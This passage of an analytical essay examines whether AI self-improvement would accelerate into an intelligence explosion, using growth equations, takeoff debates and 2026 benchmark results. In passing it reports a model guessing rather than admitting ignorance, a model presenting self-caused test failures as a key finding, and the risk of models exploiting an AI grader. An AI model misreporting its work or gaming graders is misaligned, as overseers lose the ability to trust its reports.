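People would presumably reorganise their work around whatever was scarce. If AI took over coding, programmers could help with the parts that AI does badly. Jones and Tonetti's calculation leaves this out because it holds the output of other tasks fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes it, which makes a large difference. In that model, human researchers all move to the tasks that AI can't do, and tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.61. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output up to about 370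 times. With an elasticity of zero, the limit would be 10 times, as in Amdahl's law.

This limit also rises as AI learns more tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast automation might advance. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes successfully half the time. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. In the model, self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to need less computing power per task, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and the computing power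 needed to run AI was usually the tighter limit.

These estimates treat a task's length as its difficulty. That seems reasonable for programming but doubtful for judgement, since choosing a research problem can take only a minute and still be hard to do well. The model is a good reply to people who think human labour will be the bottleneck, but not to those who think chips will be, because it leaves out the compute that experiments need.

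Smaller experiments could help with the shortage of chips. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size predicts what would happen at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling on the speed of research but doesn't remove it. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The supervision experiment's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests this may not be easy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pre-training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest. If so, small experiments can miss much of the value of an improvement.

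Better algorithms also let a company do more with the compute it already has. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the same chips can train three times as many models of that level a year later. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the largest models benefit from the same improvements. A company that uses them to build a better top model can still run only as many experiments at the new top level as it could at the old one. Better algorithms therefore ease the compute shortage only if research on weaker models is good enough.

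Companies can also buy more chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's rule would multiply total research input by about 1.6 each year even if AI stopped getting better at research. That would speed up progress, but the speedup would depend on factories and investors as well as on AI improving itself.

If AI gets around some bottlenecks but not others, progress may come in bursts, which Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model uses equal amounts of compute for two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total compute needed falls by almost half, then hardly falls any further until AI can improve the other process too. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

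Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain would be only about 9% per point. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times, it would be about 6%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

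## Whether self-improvement starts gradually or at a sharp threshold

Claim 5 of the rival argument rests on the assumption that nothing dramatic will happen when the self-improvement loop becomes strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Whether that is right depends on how the loop behaves below and above that threshold.

### A growth equation for the loop

Economists who study innovation use a simple equation for how fast a technology improves. For AI software it is

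$$g = k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- A is software efficiency, or how much work of a given quality AI can do with a given stock of chips.
- g is the growth rate of A, for example 5% a month.
- S is research effort, whether it comes from people or AI.
- λ measures how well added effort pays off. At 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth. Below 1, it produces less, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
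- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At 1, the same effort produces half as much growth each time efficiency doubles.
- k is a constant.

If a fixed group of people does all the research, S stays the same while A rises, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles too. The added effort multiplies growth by 2 to the power λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2 to the power β. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and is exponential if r is exactly 1, with every doubling taking equally long.

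Here is how many months successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first takes 12 months:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.3 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 17.0 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 24 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Tenth | 57 | 12 | 3.4 |

At r = 1.25, β is 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. The difference is very large by the tenth doubling, but even at r = 1.25 the tenth doubling doesn't begin for five and a half years.

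Closer to the boundary, the second doubling takes 11.8 months at r = 1.02 and 12.2 months at r = 0.98. Nobody can measure software efficiency precisely enough to detect that ten-day difference. The equation has an exact boundary at r = 1, but a company that had just crossed it would see no change for years unless r kept rising.

AI progress could start to accelerate while people are still doing much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better software, and growth accelerates if the product is above 1. Suppose r is 1.25. If AI does all the research, a 10% gain in efficiency adds 10% to research effort, so growth accelerates. If people still do part of the work, the same gain might add only 8%, which would keep growth steady, since 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. If r were 2, adding 5% would be enough to keep growth steady. If r were below 1,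 progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. Good left out the condition that r must be above 1 when he claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which creates another feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would together pass the threshold of 1. But the economic loops are slower, because a company needs more than a year to build a chip factory and only a day to install new software.

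### Estimates of r

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a fully automated loop could plausibly overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden simulated the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought such an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten.

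Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with a loop that slows down.

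These figures could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly in the period they studied, and some methods, such as the Transformer, help far more on large models than on small ones. An estimate that credits those gains to research alone overstates r for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, and including them would raise r. These estimates measure reductions in the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on reductions in the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

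Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both triple each year, so r is exactly 1, which is the boundary. But they also list estimates in which efficiency grows 3.5-fold or tenfold a year. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 1.1 or 2.1. All these figures include compute among the research inputs, so r for added labour alone would be lower.

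The evidence therefore doesn't show which side of the boundary a fully automated loop would fall on, though most of the central estimates are above 1. How fast it would accelerate is even less certain. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. This uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Ord notes that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 1, reaching ten times the speed would still take only about 23 months. So r alone determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

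### Why growth cannot be infinite

When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. At r = 1.25 in the example above, that period is 93 months, by the end of which software efficiency would pass every finite number.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. He treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality before that date, much as physicists treat infinities in their models. Animal populations often grow exponentially until they run short of food, then level off in an S-shaped curve. Accelerating growth in AI could level off too, and AI could still improve a great deal before it does.

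The height of the ceiling is mostly guesswork. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden set it partly by asking people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended further down, early stalls would presumably become more likely too.

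A fixed supply of chips could also limit self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's abilities only up to a limit set by the compute used to train it. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, models would stop improving once they reached that limit, even if AI researchers kept inventing better algorithms.

Ord adds that efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, which is the time from one improved AI to the next, shrinks towards zero. Suppose every generation takes three months, and efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on. After ten generations, or two and a half years, efficiency would be about 36 million billion times higher, but still finite. If the first generation instead took six months and each later one took half as long as the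 one before, infinitely many would fit into a year, and even a small fixed gain from each would add up without limit.

Some large training runs now last three months or more. Developers can shorten the improvement loop by post-training an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord also found equations in which growth outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for abilities that become infinite in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less, which does not require abilities to become infinite.

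### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a sharp threshold in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

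Fermi's team raised k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, by adding layers to the pile one at a time. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Once the team withdrew the control rods from the finished pile, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky concluded that there is a huge difference between an AI improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. Developers could likewise improve AI gradually and still get a sudden change in what it does.

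This counters the common assumption that steady inputs must produce steady results. It also explains why experience with weak AI might be a poor guide to stronger AI, because an observer learns little about a chain reaction that keeps going by watching many that fizzle out.

But Fermi knew which layer to expect because he had measured the neutrons as the pile grew. A single splitting starts a chain of about 10 splittings in total when k is 0.9, about 100 when it is 0.99, and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994. Because the chains grow so much before the reaction becomes self-sustaining, someone who measures them can predict the threshold. If self-improvement works in the same way, each human discovery should lead to more and more AI discoveries for some time before the loop can continue without human discoveries.

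The reactor was also controllable only because its neutron generations were long enough. Nearly all the neutrons emerge almost at once, but the fewer than 1% that emerge seconds later stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second. Without those late neutrons, Yudkowsky notes, the same k of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. For an AI that needed three months to produce its successor, a k of 1.0006 would mean one doubling every 289 years. How sudden the crossing would be therefore depends on how far and how quickly k rises above 1, and on how long each round of self-improvement takes.

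Another difference is that a nuclear reaction stops below k = 1, whereas software keeps improving below r = 1, only more slowly each time. Crossing r = 1 would therefore change the kind of progress rather than start it, which makes this threshold less dramatic than the one Fermi crossed.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

Another argument for a sharp threshold is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Similarly, a computer that can run any program is universal, and more speed or memory doesn't make it more universal. On this view, a mind is general if it can invent new concepts and use them to invent others, so that it can work out subjects nobody has taught it. Until an AI system has this ability, it needs examples, rewards or experiments from outside each time it enters a new field. Once it started to work without them, its progress might change abruptly.

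The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports the idea of a sharp threshold. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. A small difference between the brains seems to have produced an enormous difference in ability.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so an easy gain in that skill went unrealised until other pressures happened to favour it. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities and will take such gains as soon as they can. He also expected them to build general but weak systems, because generality would be valuable enough to pursue early.

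People who think generality is all or nothing can argue that AI has made its discoveries so far without inventing new concepts. A language model has absorbed far more physics and biology than any one person, so it can connect facts that no human expert has seen together. This may be true of some discoveries, but it makes the theory difficult to test. One test would be to train a system only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. But the system might pass by combining known ideas if the period is only a few years, and nearly all humans would fail if it ran from 1940 to 2020, even though the theory counts them as general. A better test might be to remove one field from the training data, such as the study of how hard problems are for computers, and give the system the questions that led people to create the field.

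Even if the property is all or nothing, the abilities behind it could improve gradually. Suppose a system builds each new idea on the previous one, and each step has a 90% chance of being correct. It will reason for about 10 steps on average before making a mistake. At 99% it will last about 100 steps, and at 99.9% about 1,000. An observer would see the system work alone for longer and longer, but it could continue indefinitely only if it corrected all its own mistakes.

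Knowing that an AI has the property would also not be enough to predict how fast it improves. For example, an AI might improve itself by trying random changes, with the first gain taking a week and each later one taking five times as long as the one before. It would have the property in full, because it can improve without limit and without human help, but its tenth gain would take about 37,000 years.

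Defenders reply that a truly general system would be fast because it could think instead of waiting for experiments. AI learned to predict protein shapes from data that biologists already had, so existing data may well contain many other discoveries that people have missed. This is a good reason to expect large gains in some sciences, but it is less convincing for AI research, where promising ideas often fail when somebody trains a model to test them.

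### Removing the last human step

The case for a jump is probably strongest at the point where AI takes over the last of the research work. Until then, the work people still do limits how much automation can speed up research, as Amdahl's law describes, and that limit disappears once people do none of it.

If AI could suddenly replace all the researchers at the leading AI companies at today's running costs, the research workforce might also grow a thousandfold or more. Those companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about half a million tokens on work that might take a person a full day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would be enough for the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either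 way.

That calculation uses every chip OpenAI has for running models, including those that serve customers, and assumes that an AI system capable of expert research would need no more compute to run than current systems. Chan and colleagues add that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their human researchers, and so they expect large gains from having more. But the gain from adding researchers can be much smaller than the loss from removing them. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster.

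The size of the jump also depends on how much faster AI already is at the rest of the work. If AI works 100 times faster than people, and people still do 1% of the work, research goes about 50 times faster than it did with people alone. Handing that 1% to AI only doubles the speedup, to 100 times. If AI works 10,000 times faster than people, handing over the same 1% raises the speedup from about 99 times to 10,000 times.

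Christiano replies that people would have stopped being such a tight bottleneck by then, because companies don't have to wait until AI is as good as people at the last step. Suppose that step is choosing experiments, and AI wastes half of its choices. If having people choose slows research by a factor of 100, a company would do better to let the AI choose and throw half the results away. It would hand over the step as soon as the gain in speed outweighed the loss in quality, when output would be about the same either way. After that, research effort would rise freely with software efficiency, so the pace could start to climb more steeply, but it need not jump.

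This works only if a company can trade quality for speed. If AI researchers have bad judgement about what is worth studying, they might all go in the same useless direction, and working a hundred times faster would not help. The argument also assumes that the company is free to choose. If a law or a safety policy kept people in charge of the last step long after AI could do it, the decision to drop that rule could cause a large jump in a single day, and someone would know the date.

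### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small one, might build an AI that improved itself until it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations that inventors across the economy trade, copy and build on, so an AI working alone would have to outdo everyone else's research combined.

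Hanson expected growth to be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years with industry. Another change of the same size, he wrote, might make it double every week to every month. But farming and industry had spread beyond any single village or workshop, and he expected machine intelligence to spread in the same way.

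Hanson has since turned out to be right in some ways. No small team has built a seed AI, and frontier AI takes huge amounts of money, chips and data. But a company can now use its best models in its own research before anyone outside has them, so progress may spread less freely than Hanson supposed. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. If software efficiency doubles once a year, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as efficient. A company could therefore pull far ahead through continuous growth alone.

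Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world, but disagreed that it would do so suddenly. He argued that before anyone builds a system with a decisive advantage, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful, and people will already be using it, earning money from it and reacting to it. By the same reasoning, he expected "AI that is mediocre at self-improvement" to come before AI that is great at it.

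The record up to 2026 fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse system comes first. AI systems were finishing lines of code for programmers years before they could run experiments, and they could run experiments before they could choose good ones. Yudkowsky would reply that the last slightly worse system might have a k of 0.9994, just below the threshold, and still behave differently from a system just above it. Christiano's argument also leaves out how much time passes between the slightly worse system and the better one. In 2018, important systems came several years apart, so people had time to react. If new generations arrived every week, the argument could still be true, but people would have only a week to react.

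Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy has usually taken decades to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster global growth than ever before.

### Jumps, fast growth and late news

Much of this debate runs together three things that can look alike from outside.

A discontinuity is a single step that jumps far above the earlier trend. If software efficiency had been doubling every year and one new method then made it 1,000 times higher, that would be a discontinuity, because about ten years of progress would have arrived at once.

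Growth can be fast without having a sharp threshold. Suppose efficiency takes 12 months to double, then six, then three, and so on. Within two years it would be doubling every week, then every day, but it would still pass through every intermediate level. This might look like a jump to someone who compared only the start and the end, though an engineer who was there throughout would have seen each stage, perhaps too briefly to respond.

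Ordinary growth can look like a sudden jump if the public learns about it late. If a company's best internal system improves by 10% a month, and the company shows the public a new one once a year, people will see it become about three times better all at once.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. A product launch might be surprising because the company worked in secret for a year. Smooth progress inside a company doesn't mean that governments will have time to respond. For claim 5, only a true discontinuity, of the three, would give AI development a clear threshold, and even then people would have to agree that the jump was the one that mattered.

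### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026, and the growth equation helps to separate them.

In one scenario, the trend stalls. Good research judgement might not come from more compute and data, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. An r below 1 would not be enough to cause a stall. With r at 0.8, software efficiency still grows without limit, and in the earlier example even the tenth doubling takes less than five years. Abilities would level off only if the loop reached a ceiling or lost something it depends on.

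In another scenario, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes the evidence points towards this future, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1% of the original work themselves, or 0.1% if the company did the work of 100,000. Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck.

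These gains, which it calls compounding, would compound only while the human share kept shrinking. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and people without AI would double software efficiency in 12 months. If AI raised research effort a hundredfold and then stopped adding to it, efficiency would rise a hundredfold in about a year. By then ideas would be 100 times harder to find, and growth would be back to its old rate. People living through that year might reasonably think an intelligence explosion had begun, even though the feedback loop had never closed and growth was already slowing.

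The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms, while people mostly oversee and check the work. In this scenario, r determines whether progress speeds up. At 1.25 the closed loop would accelerate, but at 0.8 each new generation would take longer than the last, even if a company had removed every person from its research.

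## Whether faster AI research would close the remaining gaps

The growth equation tracks software efficiency and has no term for the kinds of work that AI does badly. An accelerating loop could therefore leave AI systems with many of their original weaknesses, unless some of the research went into fixing them. Claim 4 of the rival argument is that faster research can close these capability gaps, meaning kinds of task on which an AI system is still clearly worse than capable people. Whether this is true depends on the gap.

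### How developers close a gap

In one job from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance jobs, a client sends a scanned floor plan and asks for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but that the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

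Developers who wanted to fix this would go through four steps:

1. **Find the weakness.** Somebody has to open the 3D file, because the picture looks fine.
2. **Build training tasks and a way to grade them.** Developers could generate thousands of floor plans with known measurements and write a program that checks whether the walls and doors in the finished file are in the right places.
3. **Train the model.** It attempts the tasks and receives a reward when the file passes.
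4. **Check whether the skill carries over.** The developers try the model on unfamiliar buildings, different software and real clients' requests. If it fails, they go back to the second step and make the tasks more varied.

AI systems can write the floor plans, the grading program and the training code, so faster AI research should speed up most of this work. The grading is the easiest part to get wrong. A program that checked only the picture would reward the fake, and training would then produce more convincing fakes.

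The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted the agent until it agreed with people about older models, then used it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Inspecting such work properly requires operating professional software, one of the things today's agents do worst, so the AI judge shared this weakness with the systems it was judging. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for choosing the better of two models. But a developer who trained a model to satisfy this judge would risk teaching the model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

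The more skills carry over, the fewer times developers have to repeat the process. If training on bathrooms also improves work on engagement rings and circuit boards, a few rounds might be enough. If skills don't carry over at all, and 1,000 gaps remain that each take four weeks to close, closing them one at a time would take 77 years, but 100 teams of AI agents working in parallel would finish in about nine months. So Claim 4 could be true without much carry-over, provided there are enough chips and somebody can grade all 1,000 skills.

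### What different gaps need

Gaps differ in what developers need to close them, and faster research doesn't supply all of it.

| What closing the gap takes | Examples | What faster research can speed up | What it can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computing power | Memory across sessions, use of tools | Almost all of the work | The supply of chips |
| Feedback that is slow or hard to grade | Long projects, judgement, taste | Building tasks and training AI critics | Waiting for results; agreeing on what is good |
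| Data or machines from the physical world | Robotics, laboratory work | Simulation and control software | Building robots; growing cells |

Some gaps belong in more than one row. A chemist needs judgement as well as a laboratory, for example.

### Games, memory and guessing

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how fast a gap can close when software and computing power are enough. A computer can score every game at once, and the games don't depend on the physical world or even on language. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models could do almost none of it. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, was surprised to find two new models below 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the score of a slightly later model, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records the jump in scores in July.

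| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its hidden reasoning | September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize noticed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A moderate improvement in working out rules could therefore raise the score a lot. Astra could also make up for some weaknesses as it went along by building tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run its own code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, added rules for combat and then a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

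Long-term memory has improved too, though critics might not accept the method. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up during a long session, programming agents used to condense the session into a summary, which OpenAI says could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. The company's Codex programming tool now lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

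Such a system can use notes it wrote days earlier, but its weights stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this another capability contortion. Notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to play the violin. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, still listed flexible long-term memory and learning on the job among the core abilities in which AI agents lagged behind people. The score of zero no longer describes what users get, but the gap remains open if closing it means that the network itself learns from experience. An AI that does research may not need to learn this way, since human scientists also rely on laboratory notebooks.

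Faster research should help with memory more than with most other gaps. Even a test of whether a system remembers what it learned over work that would take a person a year needn't last a year, because the system can do the work much faster.

But even when software alone could close a gap, developers have to work on that gap specifically. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported a rate of 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with Astra's rate would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and the one with Argon's rate would give one or two.

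Better models don't always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Argon at programming, but its rate was 11%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many tasks but more prone to making things up. One possible reason is the scoring. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other response rewards guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. A self-improvement loop optimized for scores on tests without such a penalty could widen this gap.

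### Work that is slow or hard to grade

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is harder to grade than a game. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Professionals spent about 25 hours and earned nearly $600 on the average project. The main score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

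The best agent managed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had managed 38 (15.8%). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, each scored about 21%.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the longer ones. They took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is further evidence against using the time a task takes people to measure its difficulty for AI, as the simulations based on METR's time horizon do.

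Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a tougher test on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed correcting or redoing. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard. One gap had closed, though, since Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try.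 Epoch AI therefore dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Taste is harder still to grade. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model had used other agents as critics, but it noticed none of these faults until Mollick pointed them out. It then fixed each one within minutes. Critics do help with other work. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a separate agent reviewed each project and sent it back for revision. An AI critic can compare a file with a client's instructions more easily than it can tell that a website is boring.

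Faster research could produce better critics and make more use of each correction from a person like Mollick, but it can't always shorten the wait for results. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. Mollick found the plan plausible but stopped before the launch. Learning whether it worked would have taken up to a year. A developer who launched 1,000 such businesses at once would get 1,000 results to train on, but would have to wait just as long for them.

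AI research is an exception, because much of its feedback comes from experiments that AI can run. If AI agents can finish a six-month human research project in two and a half weeks, they also find out ten times sooner whether the project was worth doing. An AI that improves itself might therefore develop good judgement about AI research well before it does about business or education.

### Robots and the physical world

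General language models now have some skill at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with only its own notes and code to help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always played the right tune on a toy piano and always completed a sum on an abacus. But in the models' 90 combined attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

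Robot control is also a good place to look for carry-over from programming, because the models control robots by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that the better a model was at programming, the better it usually was at controlling robots. But the newest top models did far better than their programming scores predicted. Programming improved only a little from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the odds of beating a given rival at robot control rose about sixfold. Programming improved much more from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, but those odds rose by only 50%.

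Playground, which evaluates robots, believes that some companies have trained their models specifically for robot control, though it says public results can't establish the cause. If Playground is right, general progress closed part of the gap and deliberate work on robotics closed much more. A loop that improved only programming would still produce better robots as a side effect, but more slowly than one aimed at robotics.

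Developers can do a lot of this work without robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a model that trained on drills based on human movement, practised football against itself for more than 140 simulated years, and then played on real robots. Simulated practice takes only chips and time, so faster research and more compute can provide more of it. But it is useful only if the simulation behaves like the real world, which is harder to achieve for a wet towel than for a football.

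A short instruction can sometimes replace practice. In October 2026 tests on the simulator RoboColiseum, described by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until somebody told it to use the handles. Efficient learners also need fewer physical trials. Astra needed 52% fewer actions per level than the typical person on ARC-AGI-3, and a model with a similar advantage with real objects would save a lot of time and break fewer things.

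Real robots remain slow and expensive to run this way. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark, Playground found that the best language model fully succeeded one time in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. If models kept improving at the pace since September, the best one would succeed nine times in ten after another year, but at the slower pace of the past two years it would succeed about a quarter of the time. Better software can't remove every delay. A company can copy a new control program to a million robots in a day, but somebody has to build the robots first. Cells that take a week to grow in a laboratory will still take about a week when an AI designs the experiment.

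### Who closed the gaps

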